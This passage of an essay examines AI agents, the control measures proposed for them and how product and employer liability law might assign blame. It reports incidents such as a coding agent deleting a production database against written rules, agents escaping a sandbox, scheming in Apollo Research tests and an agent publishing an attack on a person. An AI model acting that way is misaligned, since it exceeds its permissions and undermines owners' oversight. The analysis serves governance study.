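Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, likewise criticised picturing advanced AI as a single rational agent. He proposed a large collection of AI services, each doing a bounded task. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a non-agentic "Scientist AI", which would form theories about the world and answer questions with probabilities, but pursue no goals in it. One intended use, which assumes that other people will build agents, is to guard those systems by estimating the chance that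 an agent's next action will cause harm and blocking the action if the chance is too high.

The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that tool AIs will become agents because agents outperform tools, partly by being faster. Suppose an AI takes 60 minutes to do a job and a human takes 10 to check it. If a better AI does its part in one minute, the total falls from 70 minutes to 11. Further improvements to the AI can save at most one more minute, but removing the checker saves ten. Checkers can also make results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, wins increasingly came from exploiting the human partner's mistakes from around 2007, according to Gwern.

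Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, since a system that chooses its own data and experiments can learn more from them. An agent can always limit itself to answering questions, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool, provided it has learned when not to act. This argument only concerns performance, and a more capable system may still be worse to own.

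Even a pure tool may be less passive than it looks. Its summary of a plan can leave out a drawback people would care about. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool asked for the best plan might recommend using itself as an agent, because it may be the most capable resource its owner has.

By 2026 the market had largely moved toward agents, as Gwern predicted. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel list early signs from 2024, when Salesforce set a target of a billion agents by the end of 2025, Microsoft announced autonomous agents for businesses, and Anthropic enabled its Claude model to operate a computer. OpenClaw then let anyone run an agent on a laptop for free. Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents to get ahead of rivals, but he pictured a greedy programmer defying conventional wisdom about safety. Instead, agents arrived as ordinary products for fixing code and managing calendars.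 If Anyone Builds It explains that users want them and they make business sense.

Karnofsky was right that suggesting an action and executing it are separable steps, but that separation turned out to make agents easier to build. Predicting text is about as tool-like as training gets, yet a fairly short scaffolding program can execute a language model's suggestions instead of displaying them. Gwern notes that GPT-3, an early language model, could already imitate agents well.

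The tool proposal may still work for particular actions. A hospital can let an agent draft prescriptions and require a doctor to approve each one, because a few minutes' delay does less harm than a wrong dose. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, think businesses will often have similar reasons to keep control. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters can slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to remove the human to continue.

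## The case that ordinary precedents still suffice

Some defenders of the old lessons accept that AI agents choose their own steps but deny that this changes much. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the fullest version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They compare AI with electricity, and by "normal" they mean that it will change society over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and that people can govern it by similar means. They call AI a tool, but most of their argument would still hold if agents chose every step themselves, because it depends on conditions outside the AI system.

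### From capability to impact

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into four stages: researchers invent a method, such as the language model; companies build products with it; people and firms adopt the products; and use spreads through the economy as workplaces, habits and laws adjust. Faster progress at the first stage does little to speed up the rest. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity made little difference to measured productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers to benefit from it. Generative AI looked similar in August 2024, when 40% of American adults used it but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

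In a 2025 restatement in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they stress that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a company develops it. The many steps between development and deployment give regulators, employers and users many chances to intervene. Many limits on an AI system's power also lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. Even if a model made itself ten times better at chemistry, a drug trial in human volunteers would still take months.

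Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep growing indefinitely, so they disagree with their opponents mainly about where to intervene. People who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, often doubt that anyone could keep such a system from gaining power. They therefore focus on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep the system from gaining dangerous power.

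### Control without alignment

According to the restatement, achieving control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Narayanan and Kapoor propose methods that come mostly from computer security and accident prevention, and that engineers used long before AI agents existed. Each method relies on an assumption about the system it is used to control.

Least privilege means giving a person or program access only to what a task requires. An agent that drafts invoices, for example, gets access to the customer list but not the bank account. The method doesn't depend on what the agent is trying to do, which makes it attractive for systems whose goals nobody can check. But it works only if the people who set the permissions know what each one allows, and the agent cannot gain additional permissions.

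Approval steps depend on a reviewer who understands the proposed action and has time to think about it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this holds when a person must approve everything, because either the reviewer starts approving actions without scrutiny or the firm loses to a less careful rival. They prefer systems that refer only risky or uncertain decisions to a person, which works if the system can recognise those decisions.

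An audit, whether before release or at intervals afterwards, is reliable only if the system behaves in use much as it does under examination, and an agent may not. Monitoring a system while it runs avoids this problem, but somebody must notice any misbehaviour early enough to act. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but they regard it as an engineering problem, partly because investigators can look inside a model and use other AI systems to help detect deception.

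A circuit breaker automatically stops a system when a measurement passes a limit. Stock exchanges, for example, use them to halt trading when prices fall too fast. A circuit breaker can act at machine speed, so it partly addresses Norbert Wiener's worry that people would reach the off switch too late. But it works only if trouble shows up in the measurement before the damage is done. A limit on outgoing email would stop an agent that sends 10,000 messages in a minute, but not one that sends a single message containing a client's medical records.

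Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend making actions reversible. This assumes less about the agent than any other method, since it only requires that the agent can't destroy the means of undoing its work. It helps a great deal with files, but does very little for something like the post about Scott Shambaugh, which people had already read.

These controls don't depend on the system being passive, so the argument that old rules assumed passivity is not a reason to reject them all. It does raise doubts about particular assumptions, especially that an agent cannot obtain more access than its owner intended.

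### Lessons from delegating to people

In Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, the journalist Timothy Lee points out that people already delegate work to other people, who may pursue their own interests. Lee thinks that many of the methods for supervising people will work on AI agents, and that some will work better on agents than on people.

Lee had tried Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asked permission before running potentially harmful commands. He often didn't understand what he was approving, got tired of the requests and gave blanket permission for many common commands. He found it more useful that the agent could access only the folder it was working in. Other coding agents run on a separate virtual machine for each task. The owner of an agent can cheaply do the equivalent of hiring a new person for every task and giving each one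 a separate office with only the necessary papers, which an employer can't do with people. If the result is bad, the owner deletes that copy and starts again.

The work must eventually leave the sandbox, and for that step Lee relies on a routine in which someone writes a proposal and others review it before anyone carries it out. Software companies test new code, have an experienced programmer read it, and release it to a small share of users first. Builders and medical researchers follow their own versions of this routine.

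This also responds to Gwern Branwen's argument that competition will remove the human checker. Suppose an agent designs a factory in five minutes, the company spends a month reviewing the plans, and construction takes 18 months. Skipping the review would shorten the project by only about 5%, and a mistake in the plans could delay it by far more than a month. Lee adds that banks and drug companies could already work faster with less oversight, but they keep it because the penalties for serious mistakes are high. His reply is convincing for factories and drug trials but weaker where an agent both makes the plan and carries it out in seconds, as it can with a database or a bank transfer.

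Lee takes the same view of scheming, in which an AI system hides its aims from the people it works for. Apollo Research got several models to do this by giving them one goal in their standing instructions and a conflicting goal in the user's request. Lee accepts the finding but thinks it matters little, since organisations already limit the damage that dishonest managers can do. A reader objected that a sandbox holds only an agent that can't hack its way out, and that review works only if the agent can't persuade the reviewer. Lee had said in his final paragraph that he doesn't really believe in superintelligence, and his case depends on that more than its placement suggests.

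### Whether a machine can be an agent or a worker

Other defenders of the tool view object to the words used to describe AI. Margaryan, who holds that an agent must be capable of forethought, self-correction and self-reflection, rejects even the term "collaborator" for AI because it treats a person and an artefact as the same kind of partner. She argues that describing machines as agents takes agency away from ordinary people and in practice gives it to those who design and control the machines.

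When a coding agent plans a repair and revises the plan after a failed test, its behaviour at least resembles forethought and self-correction. Margaryan could reply that the resemblance is superficial, and nothing in the behaviour would settle whether she is right. But her conclusion about responsibility doesn't require her whole definition, because we can think that an agent chooses its steps and still hold its makers and owners responsible for them.

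In *Jet Planes for the Mind*, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly (2025) disputes a claim by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that earlier software was a tool whereas AI is a worker that uses tools. O'Reilly replies that Amazon's website has long used tools too. It searches millions of products, calls one program to work out the tax and another to take payment, and sends instructions to warehouse robots and human drivers. In his view, software has always been partly a tool and partly a worker. He also worries that managers who think of AI as a worker will use it to replace staff. Those who think of it as a tool, he argues, will give staff harder and more interesting problems.

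O'Reilly concedes that Amazon's software follows logic set in advance and that newer AI can handle unfamiliar situations. He also says that an AI does what people tell it "even if it makes independent choices in how to do it". Most of the opposing case requires only that AI make such choices about how to carry out its instructions.

### The position in law and policy

Legislators can adopt much of this view without deciding what an agent is. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue, for example, that the system did not cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it. If Shambaugh sued MJ Rathbun's operator in California, the operator could not use the agent's autonomy as a defence. But Shambaugh would still have to identify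 the operator and prove a legal wrong, because the law does not create a new kind of liability.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, took a similar position in September 2026. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He argued that when a tool carries out a person's order, people don't treat the tool as the problem. *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* (Zweifel-Keegan) reports that Ferguson thinks it is too early for new laws and wants to enforce the existing ones first. The FTC has since confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Associated Press, *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers*, 2026).

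Ferguson does not want to hold developers liable for everything their systems do. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, a writing service that could generate fake reviews, because he thought a company should be liable only if it has some reason to know that a customer will break the law. He also claimed in September that audit trails showed systems following instructions in cases where companies had described them as out of control. An agent that disobeys its instructions would be a counterexample to that claim.

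Singapore published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. Organisations that follow it limit in advance what an agent can access, name people accountable for the agent, test and monitor it, and train its users. Most of these measures resemble those in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. But unlike Ferguson, the framework's drafters thought agents needed their own guidance.

The White House also prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is to make creators liable for what they build (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Legal experts doubt that current law makes creators liable in this way. The main American hacking statute requires a person to have acted intentionally. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that an agent could do things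 that would be crimes for a human while "no one could be liable under current law".

Members of Congress have proposed ways to fill the gap. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would make developers pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. That approach also has precedent, since product law already holds manufacturers liable for some defects without proof of carelessness. The experts' doubts therefore count more against relying on existing statutes than against borrowing from legal tradition.

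### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, a coding agent deleted the company's live production database, which customers depended on. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives a detailed account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

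The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, where programmers try out changes before release. It ran into a login problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. This required a token, a string of characters that serves as a program's password, and the agent found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it also allowed every other operation on the account, including deletion. In nine seconds, one command erased the database and the backups that Railway kept on the same volume. PocketOS had to restore a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent the Saturday helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records and emails.

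This was arguably a failure of permissions. A token that worked only for web addresses would have stopped the deletion, whatever the agent tried to do. Railway's website gave people 48 hours to undo the same action, but its programming interface, which software uses to send commands, deleted the volume at once. Crane asks for narrower tokens, confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, and backups stored elsewhere, all of which are ordinary engineering. Humans have made such mistakes too. In 2017 an engineer at the software company GitLab accidentally deleted a production database, and the company then found that several of its backup methods had not been working.

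PocketOS may also have removed a safeguard itself. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* notes that such agents ask permission before each action on an outside service unless the user has exempted that service, and it counts the PocketOS team among those who turn protections off.

But permissions don't explain why the agent used that token. An ordinary script that met the same login problem would have printed an error and stopped. The token had caused no trouble until a system that could look for another route found it. Written instructions also prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless a user asked for them. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A language model can produce a plausible reason after the fact, so the "confession" is weak evidence about why the agent acted. The deletion itself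 shows that the written rule did not stop the agent, and it makes Ferguson's claim about audit trails hard to apply here.

The agent's choice started the deletion, and the permissions let it succeed. The permissions are more important to fix because they are easier to change reliably. But the case also shows that least privilege has to be stricter for agents than it was for scripts. A script uses only the credentials its author chose, so a forgotten token often causes no harm, but a company running an agent has to consider every credential the agent can reach.

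Railway drew a similar lesson. Mahmoud Abdelwahab admits on the company's blog that agents are stretching the assumptions behind its programming interface. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway recovered the lost data and extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through that interface.

### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in 2025. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI systems will begin to improve themselves in a loop, leading to abilities that make Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurances irrelevant.

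Its writers also think that AI spreads faster than Narayanan and Kapoor believe, because the boldest users set the pace. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their restatement that surveys of doctors' AI use include tasks such as transcribing notes. In an American Medical Association survey, only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two sides disagree about current adoption partly because they count different things as use.

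The AI Futures writers concede that ordinary control methods are valuable while AI is close to human level, and might work indefinitely if AI never went much further. They object that these methods depend on the opponent being limited. A good password and a spam filter protect most people from most criminals, but not from a national intelligence service that wants their data badly enough. Intelligence services have excellent computer security and still worry about the loyalty of their own staff. By the same reasoning, people who employ a very capable AI need to know that it isn't working against them.

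Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer the reply point by point because they thought it mostly didn't address their arguments. They do say that self-improvement is not central for them because a better design can't overcome bottlenecks in the outside world. In a footnote, they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself in a loop.

Their answer works better for the economy than for safety. A firm has to persuade customers, retrain staff and satisfy regulators before AI changes how it works, and a more capable model can't skip all of these steps. But in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that an attacker can do harm without waiting for slow adoption. So can an agent that acts against its owner's wishes. No one had to adopt a new process before the agent at PocketOS could delete a database. The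 external limits on agents like that are mainly the controls on the systems they can reach, and someone has to build those controls well.

### How the predictions have held up

The prediction of slow economic change has been fairly accurate. The later essay cites the journalist Derek Thompson's finding that American economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's account of diffusion, but it is weak evidence of which side will prove right, because the AI Futures writers expect the decisive changes to come through AI companies, governments and armed forces, not through the general workforce.

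Recent evidence casts more doubt on their prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections. They reasoned that humans are already near the limit of what anyone can know in advance. By the summer of 2026, the best AI systems had matched a team of professionals in a comparison by Metaculus, a forecasting site. The prediction still stands because the systems did not outperform the professionals, but if the reasoning is right, AI should not go on to outperform humans by much.

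Narayanan and Kapoor also expected an AI system to prove itself in less important work before anyone gave it access to consequential decisions. PocketOS did put its agent in a less important environment, but the agent reached the live database through a token that nobody had meant to give it, so PocketOS never extended its trust gradually.

The claim that control is not particularly hard has held up worst. In 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Zweifel-Keegan blames improper sandboxing, which fits the view that better use of known methods would have prevented the break-in. But OpenAI has far more expertise and money than most companies that deploy agents. If it can get a sandbox wrong, a small firm that has forgotten a token in a file will find control harder than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest.

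## AI as a product

When a company's controls fail and an AI agent does damage, somebody has to bear the cost. Product liability, the law on harm from defective goods, puts much of it on the manufacturer. Courts developed these rules for products like cars, medicines and power saws, and claimants have begun to use them against chatbot makers. An advantage of this approach is that courts don't have to decide whether an AI system is really an agent. The rules are harder to apply when the harm comes from an action that the system chose long after its sale.

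### How product liability works

A person who sues for negligence must prove that someone was careless. Under strict product liability, the claimant must instead prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, so even a careful manufacturer can lose. The usual justification is that manufacturers are best able to prevent defects and can spread the cost of those that remain over all their customers.

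American courts distinguish three kinds of product defect. If a power saw leaves the factory with a cracked blade, it has a manufacturing defect, because it departs from its maker's own design. If the whole range lacks a blade guard, the saws have a design defect. If the saw throws splinters and the manual doesn't tell users to wear goggles, the defect is a missing warning.

A design defect is harder to prove than a cracked blade because every design involves compromises. Many courts apply a risk-utility test, which weighs a design's dangers against its benefits. They expect the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design, a practical change that would have made the product safer at an acceptable cost. Suppose a company sells 100,000 saws without guards, which would have cost $12 each, or $1.2 million in total. If the guards would have prevented 25 injuries costing $80,000 each,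 they would have saved $2 million, and leaving them out was unreasonable. If they would have prevented only ten, they would have saved $800,000, and the design would probably pass. Applying this test comes close to judging whether the designer was careless, even though the liability is nominally strict. Courts in some states instead ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and California lets claimants use either test.

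The claimant must also show that the harm probably would not have happened without the defect and was of a foreseeable kind. A worker who would have removed a machine's guard anyway cannot recover damages because the guard was missing. Claimants can sue the manufacturer, the maker of a defective component, and usually the distributor and the shop. Someone who only used the product is not liable under these rules, but may be liable for their own negligence.

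A defect in a language model can resemble both a design defect and a manufacturing defect. Every copy of a model is identical, so a harmful tendency appears in all of them, as a design defect would. But the developer never chose that tendency, so it also resembles the cracked blade. Herbosch (2025), a law professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that courts should treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This would help claimants a good deal, because they would no longer need to propose a better design. But a cracked blade departs from a blueprint, and nobody draws a blueprint of a model's behaviour. The nearest equivalent may be the documents in which some developers describe how their models should act. Herbosch thinks AI agents call for adjustments of this sort rather than a new body of law.

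### Chatbots in American courts

These rules apply only to products, and American courts have usually classed software as a service, as Haykel (2025) notes in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Courts have also refused to treat ideas and words as products. Claimants who blamed video games or the Dungeons and Dragons books for a death lost because their complaint was about what the games and books expressed.

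Apps fall somewhere in between. In a 2022 Florida case, a person hit by a Lyft driver sued the company, arguing that its app had distracted the driver. The court accepted that the app was a product because the complaint was about how the app worked, not about any idea in it.

The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied the same distinction to a chatbot in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with chatbots that played *Game of Thrones* characters. Garcia complained about content, such as sexual messages and remarks about suicide, and about the app's design. She alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and imitated human mannerisms. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations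 were possible only because of these alleged design defects, so she let the product claims proceed to the extent that they arose from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it.

The judge made that ruling early in the case, when a court must assume that the claimant's allegations are true. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. The ruling has still been influential. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, presents it as extending to AI the reasoning that courts had used for social media.

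Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents brought a similar claim in California, *Raine v. OpenAI*, alleging both a defective design and a failure to warn. Malik reports in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* that OpenAI argues, among other defences, that Raine misused the product. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped the case with eleven others, against the wishes of Raine's father, and paused them all until a coordinating judge could take over. The claimants' lawyers had proposed the title "ChatGPT Psychological Harm Litigation". The Superior Court of California's order is instead titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), though this title does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

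The defects those lawyers list are nearly all features: a memory that stores intimate details, a humanlike manner, a habit of agreeing with the user, and a push to keep the conversation going. This fits the Florida judge's distinction, which may be even easier to apply to agents than to chatbots. When a coding agent deletes a database, the harm comes from the deletion, not from any idea the agent expressed. The distinction is harder to apply when an agent publishes a blog post, because the harm may come from what the post says.

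### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a product liability law from 1985, counts software as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. Member states must apply the directive to products that reach the market on or after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules continue to govern older products.

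The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety that the public can rightly expect or that the law requires. The claimant does not have to propose a better design. Judges must consider all the circumstances, including any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold and the likely effect of other products that people use with it. Under the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The preamble also establishes that manufacturers cannot escape liability simply by adding a warning, because a warning does not make a dangerous product safe.

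Older rules let a manufacturer avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. The new directive keeps this defence but limits it for anything the manufacturer still controls. Suppose a company sells a household robot in January and sends it a software update in March that makes it misjudge stairs and fall on someone. The company cannot avoid liability by showing that the robot was safe in January. It also cannot use the defence if the defect arose because it failed to send an update needed for safety. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, as developers can for most AI models that run on their own servers. A developer whose model people have downloaded may be able to argue that it lost control. If a system changes substantially through its own learning, the law treats it as a new product, and the ten-year limit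 on claims starts again.

Anyone suing over an AI system will find it hard to prove their case, because the company holds the records and may be the only party able to interpret them. Under the directive, a claimant with a plausible case can make the company disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely, and does not have to explain how the model works. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

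Companies still have an important defence if the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, although member states can remove it in some circumstances. This defence seems to conflict with the preamble's promise about unexpected behaviour, but the two are compatible if a developer can know that its model sometimes takes harmful shortcuts without knowing which one it will take next. A developer that has published tests showing such shortcuts would find it hard to argue that nobody could have discovered the problem.

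The directive's main weakness is the short list of harms it covers: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used solely for work, and loss of data not used for work. Only individuals can claim, so a European company in the position of PocketOS, which lost its customers' bookings to a coding agent, would get nothing. Financial loss alone is not covered either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) observes that a firm selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries but not for lost money, and that JPMorgan leaves the losses from an AI agent with the customer.

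In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability to help people bring fault-based claims, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked in October 2026 for the proposal to be revived, and that the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the EU's AI Act was enough.

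### The AI LEAD Act

The United States has no federal equivalent. The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a Senate bill from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would create one by declaring AI systems to be products. Its definition of a system's design includes the choice of training data and any "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear". A claimant alleging a defective design would have to show a reasonable alternative, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill covers much more harm than the European directive because it includes financial and reputational injury.

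Deployers would be liable as developers if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. They could also be held liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after its enactment, even if the harm occurred earlier. Its sponsors introduced it on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee the same day. wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act*, a bill-tracking page, lists no later action. The bill will lapse in January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first.

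### When the product chooses its actions

In the October debate, Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. A charger explodes because of a defect that an engineer can usually find, but an AI agent can harm someone even when every part of it works as built.

The same model can behave well in one setting and badly in another. A coding agent that deletes whatever blocks its task may be useful in a test environment and ruinous on a live system. Older products can also be safe in one place and dangerous in another. An aluminium ladder is safe in a living room and deadly against a power line, and its maker has to allow for both because people foreseeably use ladders near power lines. People also foreseeably run coding agents near live databases. An agent's behaviour is harder to foresee, though, because a general-purpose agent is used in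 far more settings than a ladder. Almost no developer could have predicted the exact steps by which the agent at PocketOS deleted the database. But courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and any developer can foresee that an agent might delete data it should have left alone.

A deeper problem is that the claimant can't point to a missing part, such as a safety guard on a machine. Training gives a model a set of tendencies, and often nobody can trace a particular action to a particular part. Still, the tendency to act harmfully can itself be the defect, and engineers can measure a tendency without explaining it. Suppose a tester gives two versions of a model the same bookkeeping job 10,000 times each. The version on sale sends threatening letters in 50 runs, while a version with extra training sends them in 10 and does the job equally well. The second version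 is an alternative design, even if nobody knows why it behaves better.

These numbers also matter for causation. If the second version would have prevented 40 of the 50 letters, there is an 80% chance that it would have prevented the one this claimant received. Civil courts normally require more than 50%. If the second version had still sent 30 letters, the chance would be only 40%, and the claim could fail even though the product was more dangerous than it needed to be. Herbosch compares this with medical negligence, where nobody can be sure that the right treatment would have saved the patient. In such cases, some American courts award damages in proportion to the lost chance of recovery, and they could do the same here.

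The method requires a safer version for comparison, so a claimant who must propose an alternative cannot do so if every available model has the same tendency. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne similarly questions whether negligence is an adequate basis for claims if reasonable care cannot remove the risk. The European test avoids the problem because it is based on the safety the public can expect. That may favor claimants or developers, depending on whether the public comes to expect agents to misbehave.

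Developers can also blame the deployer, whose instructions come between the sale and the harm. American courts have long handled similar cases in which owners altered their machines, and the manufacturer's liability generally depends on whether it could foresee the alteration. Instructing an agent is hardly an alteration, since an agent does nothing useful without instructions. Under the AI LEAD Act, a use that the developer intended would not count as modification or misuse. Under the European directive, a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. These rules work well when a deployer gives careless or ambiguous instructions. They are less convincing when the deployer orders the harm, because then the agent's obedience may be the only defect. OpenAI makes a related argument about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying that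 it could not have known what the gunman planned, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. California's AB 316 prevents developers from blaming the AI's autonomy but still lets them blame a person.

Much of the harm that agents do is to people's money or reputations. Haykel describes how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission, despite a safeguard meant to prevent this. An AI support agent at Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, invented a policy against using one subscription on several devices, and customers cancelled. Neither event would normally support a product liability claim in Europe or America. Judges have traditionally left financial loss to contracts, on the theory that buyers and sellers can decide between themselves who bears it.

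Legislators can close this gap by adding to the list of harms that the law compensates, as Durbin and Hawley propose. Other areas of law already cover part of it. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a grieving customer the wrong rule on discounted fares, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for what appeared on its website, without requiring proof that the chatbot was defective. But the traditional reason for leaving financial losses to contracts is weak for agents that deal with strangers, because someone whom an agent defames, unlike a JPMorgan customer, never had a chance to refuse any terms.

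### An approval step in the Shambaugh case

Scott Shambaugh was such a stranger. A product liability claim over the agent MJ Rathbun's post attacking him would run into difficulty because the harm was to his reputation. If it became law, the AI LEAD Act would cover reputational harm and apply retroactively, but Shambaugh would probably need to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the post.

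One candidate is for the software to hold any public post about a named person until the operator approves it. This would be cheap, since a second model could check outgoing posts for names, and a blog post loses little by waiting a few hours. But a coding agent names people in almost every reply to a maintainer, so operators would soon approve everything without reading it. A narrower rule, covering only standalone articles about a person, would rarely interrupt operators and would have held the attack on Shambaugh for approval. If a company sells a finished agent without such a step, the omission could well be a design defect.

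OpenClaw, the software behind MJ Rathbun, is a less promising target because an operator can remove any check. An agent that can run commands on the operator's computer may also have several ways to publish a file, so checking only one might not be enough.

Causation is even harder to prove. An approval step would not have stopped the post if a person wanted it, and Shambaugh's own estimate leaves a 25% chance that someone did. If nobody did, the operator would still have to be more than two-thirds likely to read the draft and refuse it for the overall chance of prevention to exceed 50%, since 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5. An operator who had told the agent not to ask about replies might well have removed the approval step on the first day, like the worker who takes the guard off the saw.

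Shambaugh could instead blame the language model for its tendency to write personal attacks. Testers could measure that tendency by giving several models the same character file and rejected proposal. But the operator switched between models from several companies, and outsiders don't know which one wrote the post. In 1980 California's highest court let women harmed by the drug DES recover damages from its manufacturers in proportion to each one's market share, because the women could not identify whose pills their mothers had taken. That worked because every manufacturer sold essentially the same drug. Language models differ in their tendency to write personal attacks, so a court would have little reason to make all their developers pay.

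His better claim is against the operator for negligence, which does not require a defect in anything.

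## AI as an employee

If MJ Rathbun had been a human employee, Scott Shambaugh might not have needed to prove that the operator was careless. Employers are usually liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, even if they hired and supervised them carefully. The employee framing applies this rule to AI agents, so responsibility falls first on the deployer, rather than on the developer as in product law. The comparison is attractive because employees have always chosen their own steps. People can also apply the rule without calling software a worker, a label Tim O'Reilly objects to. But the methods used to control employees' behavior may depend on things AI agents lack, such as wages to lose.

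### The principal-agent problem

Economists study delegation as the principal-agent problem, in which a principal hands work to an agent whose conduct it can't fully control. Suppose a bakery hires a delivery driver. It can't tell beforehand how careful he is, which economists call hidden information. Once he is on the road, it can't see how he drives, which they call hidden action. Their aims also differ, because he wants to finish early and the bakery wants its van back undamaged. If he drove well and wanted exactly what the bakery wanted, the bakery wouldn't need to watch him.

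*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) finds the same problem with AI systems. A buyer may not know whether a general-purpose assistant can do a specialised job, and may be unable to judge the work afterwards. Kolt gives the example of an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a shopping website. The instruction doesn't specify what to sell or how to treat customers. Even an agent with no interests of its own can do something its user would hate, because the written goal is only part of what the user had in mind.

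Employers deal with diverging aims partly by threatening penalties. A purely self-interested worker has no reason to cheat if

p × F ≥ G,

where p is the probability of detection, F is the penalty and G is the gain from cheating. Suppose a purchasing clerk could gain 100 from a bribe and would lose 1,000 if caught. The employer must detect at least 10% of bribes, because 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. At a detection rate of 5% the clerk expects to lose only 50, so the bribe pays. Doubling the penalty to 2,000 would make 5% enough. But if the clerk has nothing to lose, F is zero and no detection rate deters him, not even 100%.

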